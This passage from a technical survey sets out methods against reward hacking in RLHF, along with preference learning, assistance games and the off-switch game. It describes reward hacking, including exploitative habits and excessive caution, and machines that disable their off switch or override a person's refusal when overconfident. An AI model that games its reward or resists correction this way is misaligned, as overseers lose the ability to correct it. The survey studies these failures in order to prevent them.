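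log P(annotator's choice) − b · [sum over both answers of KL(code's distribution ‖ standard normal)]

The second term penalizes information in the code, so the code tends to leave out details that don't help predict preferences. The weight b sets the strength of the penalty.

During policy training, Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of the answer's Mahalanobis distance from the reward:

D = √[(s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m)]

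Here m and S are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting policy's answers. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 across those answers, moving two units from the mean along the first gives a distance of 4, and along the second a distance of 1. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning within the space of codes.

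They tested InfoRM with the distance penalty on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often it won and lost, averaged over the four models. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 70% / 9% | 41% / 21% |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 49% / 17% | 58% / 12% |
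| InfoRM with KL penalty | 55% / 16% | 32% / 26% |
| InfoRM with no penalty | 29% / 23% | 40% / 19% |

The distance penalty was much better than a KL penalty on helpfulness prompts but only slightly better on harmlessness prompts. The comparison with ensembles may be unfair, because the ensembles appear to have been used without a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues found they need. No ensemble rule was consistently best. The worst-case ensemble came closest to matching InfoRM on the two Llama models, and the mean ensemble came closest on Mistral and Qwen.

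The distance can also warn of reward hacking during training. Most of the answers that GPT-4 flagged for signs of hacking, such as repetition or excessive caution, were outliers in the space of codes. An engineer can track the share of outliers and stop training when it jumps. Outliers were a less reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model's feature space.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

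Instead of subtracting a penalty, an engineer can shrink uncertain values by division. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action as

J = μ / [1 + λ(a·σ_m + b·σ_h)]

where μ is the ensemble's mean estimate of the action's value, σ_m is the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The weights a and b set how much each kind of uncertainty counts. With λ = 2 and a = b = 0.5, an action with a mean of 4 and both standard deviations at 1 scores 1.33.

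The formula works as intended only when μ is positive, as Singha's proofs assume. When μ is negative, dividing moves the score up towards zero, so uncertainty becomes an advantage. Suppose one option has a mean of 2 and no uncertainty, and another has a mean of 3 and a denominator of 2. The first option scores higher, at 2 to 1.5. Subtracting 10 from both means doesn't change which option is better, but the uncertain one now scores higher, at −3.5 to −8. The method therefore can't safely use scores from an ordinary reward model, whose zero is arbitrary.

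Singha tested it on small grid worlds, where an agent moves towards a goal worth 10 but can instead collect a deceptive reward of 4 from trap squares. On the largest grid, the method cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. An agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but didn't use them visited it about 13 times, and an agent using the full method almost never did.

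The test favoured the method because one of the three simulated annotators gave its noisiest ratings at the traps, whereas real annotators may agree on a misleading reward. The agent could also avoid the traps without doing the task. On the smallest grid, its true return averaged −4.0, which is the return for using all 40 allowed steps, at a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal. Singha also tested simulated robots but no language models, and puts the computation needed for training at two to three times that of a method without an ensemble.

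### Checking whether an update has the right sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses doubt about the reward to adjust each training update. Here an answer's advantage A is its reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. If A has the wrong sign, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

The paper calculates how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features h, so changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δᵀ(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero has length

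Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the engineer wants to guard against. If ε is 0.6, an answer with an advantage of 1.0 and a feature distance of 2 has Δ = 0.5, and its advantage becomes −0.2. An answer with an advantage of 0.6 and a distance of 0.5 has Δ = 1.2, and its advantage becomes 0.3. Training discourages the answer with the higher score because that score depends on unusual features.

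Unlike pessimism about each answer's value, this method also weakens or reverses negative advantages that could easily be wrong. It needs only one reward model and adds almost no computation.

The table shows how often each policy's answers beat reference answers, as judged by a stronger model. "Plain" means training on a single reward model with a KL penalty. The ensemble has three members.

| Policy and task | Before training | Plain | Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | Sign method |
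|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 16% | 21% | 6% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27% | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25% | 64% | 38% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 36% | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 46% | 87% | – | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 38% | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 48% | 42% | 47% | 51% |

The uncertainty-weighted ensemble did worse than plain training on every summarisation task where the researchers tested it, but better at following instructions. In the main experiments, each member was smaller than the single reward model, so that the total size was similar. Using full-sized members didn't help Pythia 1B, which still won only 6% of comparisons.

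The sign method's largest gain, on Pythia 1B, came mostly from preventing a collapse. Plain training reached 56% before falling to 21%, so stopping it at the right moment would have recovered most of the difference. When the reward model was regularly retrained as the policy changed, plain training finished at 58%, and adding the sign method raised this to 62%. With a KL weight of only 0.001, training collapsed even with the sign method.

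### How far the gains hold on larger models

On Pythia models, the sign method's advantage over plain training fell from 39 points at 1 billion parameters to 8 at 2.8 billion and 2 at 6.9 billion. The largest model had only one training run, so the two-point difference could be chance. The researchers say small models gained more because small reward models become inaccurate sooner. The method also helped most when preference data were scarce.

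Miao and colleagues found clear gains on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the benefits don't always vanish at that size. None of these experiments trained a larger policy, so they don't establish how the methods would perform on frontier models. In the sign method's tests, the researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate under the gold model. A developer training on real human preferences has no such model and would need fresh human ratings to choose settings equally well.

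### What pessimism costs

Pessimism can stop a policy from discovering better answers. Suppose a familiar kind of answer has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new kind has an estimate of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. With normal distributions and β = 1, the pessimistic rewards are 1.98 and 1, so training favours the familiar kind. If annotators label only what the policy writes, they will see few answers of the new kind, and its estimated reward will stay uncertain. If enough labels cut that standard deviation to 0.2 and the estimate stayed at 3, the new kind's pessimistic reward would rise to 2.98.

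Distance-based penalties have a similar bias, since an answer can be unfamiliar because it is unusually good. This bias matters most when the starting policy is weak and training is meant to change it a lot.

A penalty also can't correct an error that all the reward models share, because the adversary can only reweight possibilities that p includes. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making under misspecification, where the truth is not among the hypotheses the model can represent.

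One response is to find errors in the reward directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) checks the policy for exploitative habits during training and adds penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and produced better answers than using the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on these habits didn't prevent reward hacking, and the model's test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The method takes more work, because a judge has to check every answer for the habits on the list.

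*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This doesn't involve estimating uncertainty. The method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments with learned and rule-based rewards.

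### Sending uncertain cases to a better judge

Pessimism avoids an uncertain answer, but checking the answer can settle whether it is good. Suppose the ensemble's votes give the right odds, so the disputed answer is worth 2 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. The mean rule selects this answer, which is worth 1.2 on average, and the pessimistic rule at β = 1 selects the rival, which is worth 1. A reliable check before choosing would raise the average to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. This is a gain of 0.6 over the mean rule and 0.8 over the pessimistic rule, so the check is worth making if the effort it takes, measured in the same units, is less than the gain over the rule it replaces.

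Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built this into RLHF. Their reward model reads two answers together and estimates the gap between their rewards, which avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero. It also calculates

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φᵀΣφ is the variance from a last-layer posterior and grows as a comparison becomes less like the training data. When u is below a threshold, training uses the model's estimate of the gap, divided by u so that less familiar comparisons count for less. Above the threshold, a slower and stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the answers and picks a winner or declares a tie.

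Xu and colleagues use u to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger judge. They don't use how close the predicted preference is to 50%, because a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people really disagree.

They trained the reward model on 6,766 comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, where differences in style can mislead a reward model. The table compares sending the most uncertain comparisons to the judge with sending the same number chosen at random.

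| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% took about 50 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for sending everything and 9 for sending nothing.

The effect on trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18% of comparisons to the judge raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%.

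People could also act as the judge, as Xu and colleagues suggest, and their verdicts could become new training data for the reward model. These labels would cover the current policy's own answers, which the original comparisons may not represent. The main obstacle is the number of comparisons. The Llama run that used the judge most sent it 21,363, which would take people about 700 hours at two minutes each. An engineer could instead have people judge only a sample of the uncertain answers and use the pessimistic reward for the rest.

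Routing also misses errors that the reward model makes confidently. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right 45% of the time, worse than chance. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all comparisons to the judge raised this to 65%, but sending all of them raised it to 79%. Also sending the judge a small random sample of the confident comparisons would show how common these confident errors are.

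## Learning the objective from people's choices and instructions

Pessimistic training and stronger judges limit the damage from a reward model's errors, but the policy still maximises a score. In Russell's alternative, the machine doesn't know the objective and treats everything the person does or says as evidence about it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares this to telling a machine to maximise a utility function sealed in an envelope in a safe deposit box. The machine has to guess the contents, so if the owner says the guess is wrong, it has a reason to change what it is doing.

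### Inferring a reward from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version keeps a probability for each one:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ P(choice i | R)

The first factor is the prior, and the second is the chance that a person with reward R would have made those choices. The usual model of the person is "noisily rational", meaning that better options are more likely but not certain:

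P(a | R) = exp(α·Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(α·Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of option a to someone with reward R, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choices are random, and at very large α the person always picks the best option. With two options and α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Suppose an assistant that books train tickets is unsure whether its user cares more about price or speed. Under the first hypothesis, a cheap, slow ticket is worth one point more than a fast one. Under the second, the fast ticket is worth two points more. The user buys the cheap ticket, and α is 1.

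| | Price matters more | Speed matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of buying the cheap ticket | 73% | 12% |
| Prior × chance | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Posterior after one purchase | 86% | 14% |
| Posterior after a second cheap purchase | 97% | 3% |

These posteriors depend heavily on how the assistant models the person. After a single purchase, it would assign a 99.7% probability to price mattering more if it assumed α = 3, but only 54% if it assumed α = 0.1.

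Systematic mistakes do more harm than a wrong noise level. Suppose the booking site preselects the cheap ticket, and the user accepts the default nine times out of ten without looking. After ten cheap purchases, an assistant that knows this and applies Bayes' rule correctly would put the chance that price matters more at 66%, or odds of about two to one. An assistant that applies the rule just as correctly to the same purchases, but assumes noisy rationality with α = 1, would put the odds at about 75 million to one.

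### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as one more piece of behaviour to interpret, whereas engineers usually treat it as the definition of what they want. A designer writes a reward, watches what it leads to in the situations they have in mind, and keeps it if the results look good. The reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, but only weak evidence about what they want in others.

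Let v be the weights the designer wrote for features such as terrain types, w the weights they intended, and φ(v) the average features of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment. The posterior is

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(k · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

where k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential over every reward they might have written. In one of the paper's approximations, the calculation amounts to watching k demonstrations of the behaviour that v produces and then inferring the reward from them.

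The paper's running example is a robot whose designer expects it to meet only dirt, grass and a target. After training, the robot meets lava. No behaviour in training could touch lava, so the lava entry of φ(v) is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The intended weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, so the designer's not mentioning lava is no evidence that it is harmless.

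That uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose every lava weight from −1 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, and a shortcut over two lava squares saves four steps worth 0.1 each. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut and gains 0.4. A robot that plans for the worst case counts each lava square as −1, so it values the shortcut at 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point in their appendix and use worst-case planning over weights sampled from the posterior.

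The arbitrary zero is a problem again in worst-case planning, because adding a constant to every option's features can change which option has the best worst case. The researchers tried several reference points, and measuring rewards relative to average behaviour in training worked best. They also found it more robust to take the worst case separately at each step than once for a whole route, because each dangerous terrain then needs only some sampled reward that penalises it, and no single sample has to penalise them all.

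In tests on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also handled a form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but in the test, lava produced the target's reading on one and grass's reading on the other. Since the training behaviour didn't show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, the cautious robot headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors.

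In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped, but it did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. The method also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features, and its inference requires solving a planning problem, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

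The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The paper suggests asking the designer follow-up questions. This requires a model where both the person and the machine can act.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supplies that model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. In each round, a person and a robot both observe the state s, choose actions a_H and a_R respectively, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ describes what the person wants, and only the person knows it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the person act.

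A robot can share a person's reward without copying the person's desires. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting any itself. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history.

An example from the paper shows why waiting can be best. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

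If the robot had to act first, it would do best to make 50 of each, for a value of 50. If it waits and the person makes two staples, θ is probably below a half, and 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average. Waiting is therefore best as long as the delay loses less than 17.5 in value. Asking for the exact value of θ after that would raise the average only to 67.8, so a question wouldn't be worth asking if it reduced the value by more than about 0.3. The robot needs no separate rule about when to ask, because it can weigh asking, delaying, or waiting for permission, as in the off-switch game, like any other action.

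The person also has a reason to teach the robot. At θ = 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total value is 92(1 − θ) if the person makes two staples and 51 if they make one of each, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and, by symmetry, below about 0.55.

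Teaching raises the average total only from 69.0 to 69.3 here, but because people may be teaching, a robot shouldn't assume they act as they would if nobody were watching. In the paper's simulations of a navigation task, a simulated person who visited several high-reward areas taught the robot more than one who went straight to the best area and stayed there. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. It learned nothing if it assumed pure noise, and if it assumed perfect choices, too many rewards predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

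These calculations let the two players agree on a joint plan beforehand, which the paper calls infeasible in reality. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the person's best action generally depends on what the robot currently believes, so each side must keep track of the other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for both sides to learn over repeated rounds. It compares their total reward with a benchmark of about 63% of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. After T rounds, the total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides first agree on a code linking the person's actions to the assistant's policies, the total shortfall grows only as √T.

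### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. Both players gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

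Standard reinforcement learning with PPO barely worked. Early in training, the assistant didn't know the goal and mostly placed wrong blocks, so it learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which added noise. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this might give it an incentive to stop the person from building.

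AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which actions look promising for the assistant, and how much reward is still to come. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a system for playing chess and Go, then simulates possible futures and scores each one by averaging over the predicted goals.

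The table shows results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training. "Imitator" is a simulated player trained to copy human moves, and "planner" combines that imitation with search.

| Simulated player and assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitator with best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
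| Imitator with AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |
| Planner, alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Planner with pretrained assistant | 89.8% | 240 | 2% |
| Planner with fine-tuned assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 3% |
| Planner with AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26% |

The pretrained assistant predicts the player's next move and acts only when it is confident, much like a code autocomplete tool. The fine-tuned assistant has also learned to imitate an expert human helper. In the last row, AssistanceZero has an advantage because it trained with the same simulated player that the researchers used to test it.

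The human study is better evidence. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove others like them.

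Much of this depended on a realistic model of the player. In ten minutes, real people finished 80% of the house, while a simulated player trained only to maximise reward finished 99%, the imitator 41% and the planner 75%. The planner also predicted individual human moves almost as well as the imitator, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. The data on human behaviour came from just 18 sessions with five people.

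The study doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, since the researchers didn't run full RLHF, partly because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. Building a house from a fixed plan is also easier to score than most of what people ask of an assistant. For language models, the researchers propose a version in which chat messages are the actions, one model plays a user with a hidden task, and another judges whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it could also fool the judge.

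### Values and mistakes can look the same

In the Minecraft study, the researchers gave the builders their plans, so they knew what the builders wanted. Outside such experiments, a system has to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it, and it can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Someone who always buys the cheap ticket may want to save money and choose accordingly, may have no preferences and buy it out of habit, or may hate cheap tickets and reliably choose whatever they like least.

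More data can't settle this. If a pair (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does the pair in which the person has the opposite reward and pursues it exactly backwards. Both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so an agent that initially assigns them equal probability will still do so however much behaviour it observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do with such ties, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. In an even simpler explanation, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. This is close to the shortest explanation possible in any reasonable programming language. A realistic account would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for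 example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account must be longer, but leave this as a conjecture.

An agent therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, known as normative assumptions. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Data can show that it predicts behaviour badly, but two models that predict behaviour equally well may still imply different values. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions. Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the problem, because their judgements can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

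Preference learning can still work despite this result, because any human observer would find most of these alternative explanations absurd. But designers have to build that judgement into the system, or train it on human judgements that reflect it, and the posterior will be only as good as those assumptions.

### When there may be no single ranking to find

All these methods assume that some reward function describes what the person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this as a common assumption in alignment research and lists critics of it. Rohin Shah raises two difficulties in his summary of Russell's book: people's preferences change over time, and what someone enjoys in the moment may differ from what they are later glad to have done.

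When a system learns from several people, it also has to combine their preferences, and each person may have reasons to misrepresent their own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which people reveal their preferences by choosing options for themselves before the robot acts for everyone. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose a worse option for themselves, which reduces the incentive to do it.

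A more basic objection is that some goods may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. If two options are equal, a small improvement to one should settle the choice. If they are incommensurable, it may not. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems shouldn't have a utility function at all, because a complete ranking of outcomes must violate some strong moral intuition. One of his examples, which comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations of different sizes:

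1. Some small population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making those happy people slightly happier, while adding many others whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, it is at least as good to give everyone the same welfare, slightly above that of the people added.
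4. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier is an improvement.

Steps 2 to 4 lead from the small, happy population to a huge one whose lives are still barely worth living, and the last step makes the huge one strictly better. But under the first principle, the small one is at least as good, so no complete, consistent ranking can satisfy all four principles. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because the conflict will appear in their answers too.

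Eckersley offers two alternatives. The first is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle must stay undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would determine it. When a system meets an unranked pair, it could do nothing, ask a person, look for a clearly better option or pick at random. He admits that none of these is ideal.

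The second alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. It is also a reply to the claim that the objection rules out learning a utility function, because a system can treat each candidate as possibly right without committing to any of them. Some doubt is unavoidable, though, because every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles. The probabilities of violating each principle must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n + 1 principles, Eckersley's lower bound on the largest of these probabilities is 1/(n + 1).

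This reply works only if the doubt affects what the system does. A system that maximises the average of its candidate utility functions again has a single complete ranking, and so violates one of the principles with certainty. Eckersley suggests a rule that avoids averaging. The system takes the option most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the second option's by a set margin, and otherwise asks. With a margin of 50 percentage points, a system that gave one option a 70% chance of being best and the other 30% would ask.

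But his rule ignores how much is at stake. If the first option would be better by 1 point and the second by 10, the second has the higher expected value despite its 30% chance. A distribution over utility functions keeps this information, but it needs a common scale for comparing them, and someone who believes in incommensurable values denies that such a scale exists. A designer could combine the two approaches by using expected value where the utility functions share a scale and asking a person where they don't.

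### Instructions as evidence

An instruction is also an action, and its meaning depends on what the person believed when they gave it. In Shah's example, someone asks a robot to buy a cup of coffee, which suggests they think there is reasonably priced coffee nearby. If the nearest café turns out to be hundreds of miles away, the robot should check with them before setting out. Like a written reward, the instruction is good evidence of what the speaker wants in the situation they had in mind, but poor evidence of what they want in other situations.

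OpenAI takes a similar view in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models should serve what people value and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of that. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants.

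Under the Spec, OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. The model should not cross a boundary even if it infers from context that the user would like it to. The Spec is written in ordinary language and gives no explicit prior over what people want or formula for their mistakes, so a model trained to follow it has to learn both from its training data.

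## When an uncertain agent defers to people, and when it stops

Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to ignore an instruction to stop, since it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off. He hopes that a machine unsure of its objective would let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence about what the objective is. A simple game shows when this reasoning works.

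### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one decision. A machine is considering an act that has value U for a person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it and wants to maximise value for the person. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, which is worth U.
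- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the act and waiting. The person then allows the act, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the person is rational and allows the act exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring is then worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

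Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options. Its advantage over the better of them is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the gain from deferring rather than switching off, which comes from the good acts the person allows. The second is the gain from deferring rather than acting, which comes from the harm the person prevents. If the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly best, even if the probability that the act is good is very high.

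The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free information, because the machine learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. The argument only works if the decision is linked to U. If the person pressed the switch at random, the expected value of deferring would be a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never higher than the expected value of the better option, acting or switching off.

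Suppose an act is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring is worth 8, because the person blocks the act whenever it would do harm.

### When the person can be wrong

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

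Acting is still worth 4, so the machine stops deferring when e is above 1/3. In general, if the act gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise, deferring beats acting when

e/(1 − e) < [(1 − p)/p] · (L/G)

The table keeps the gain at 10 and the loss at 20 and changes only the machine's confidence.

| Confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Gain from deferring | Error rate above which the machine acts |
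|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The machine will act without asking if the loss from asking exceeds the gain from deferring. At 98% confidence, a delay that lost more than 0.4 would stop it from asking even a person who never makes mistakes.

Acting without asking yields the act's value both in the cases the person would allow and in the cases the person would refuse, while deferring yields only the value in the allowed cases. So a machine that would otherwise act defers only if it would expect the act to be bad after a refusal. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time. If the machine is 80% confident that the act is good, a refusal lowers its estimate of the act's value from 4 to about −11, so it defers. If it is 98% confident, a refusal lowers the estimate only from 9.4 to 5.3,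 so it would treat the refusal as a mistake and act anyway.

Sometimes an agent is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

### Why calibration matters

A machine's confidence may be wrong as well. Suppose it is 98% confident in acts that are good only 80% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 8.8, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8, so its overconfidence loses 2.8 per decision. Underconfidence does less damage. If the machine is 80% confident in acts that are good 98% of the time, it defers and gets 8.8 instead of 9.4.

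Small calibration errors near certainty greatly affect when a machine defers to people. A machine that is 99.9% confident when it should be 98% confident is off by only about two points, which would count as excellent on most tests. But it would defer only to people who make fewer than about one mistake in 500 decisions, when it should defer to anyone who makes fewer than one in 25.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it defer more but do less good, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

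People are also more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, which a constant error rate ignores. If the machine's beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act of value U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrules what the machine would have done alone. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the person's decision responds strongly to U. The second is what the machine would lose if the corrections were random.

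Suppose the person judges the act's value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and the machine's mean estimate of that value is 1. If the standard deviation of the machine's estimate is also 1, then Δ = 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02, so it acts. If the standard deviation is 2, then Δ = 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32, so it defers.

### Mistakes of different kinds

Neither a normal distribution nor a particular pattern of errors is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs and any error rates, and show that five numbers are enough to find the machine's best option. These are the probability p₊ that the act is good, its average values v₊ when good and v₋ when bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the person decides correctly in each case. With p₋ = 1 − p₊, deferring is worth

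p₊ · r₊ · v₊ + p₋ · (1 − r₋) · v₋

(Their main theorem prints r₋ where 1 − r₋ belongs, but the proof has the correct term.)

In the running example, deferring beats acting by 4r₋ − 8(1 − r₊). The machine is indifferent between the two if the person blocks every bad act but also half the good ones, or if the person approves everything. If the person never blocks a good act and catches only one bad act in ten, the machine still defers, because the occasional catch is a pure gain. A machine that always waits for approval may therefore be waiting for someone who almost always gives it, so its deference doesn't show that oversight is working.

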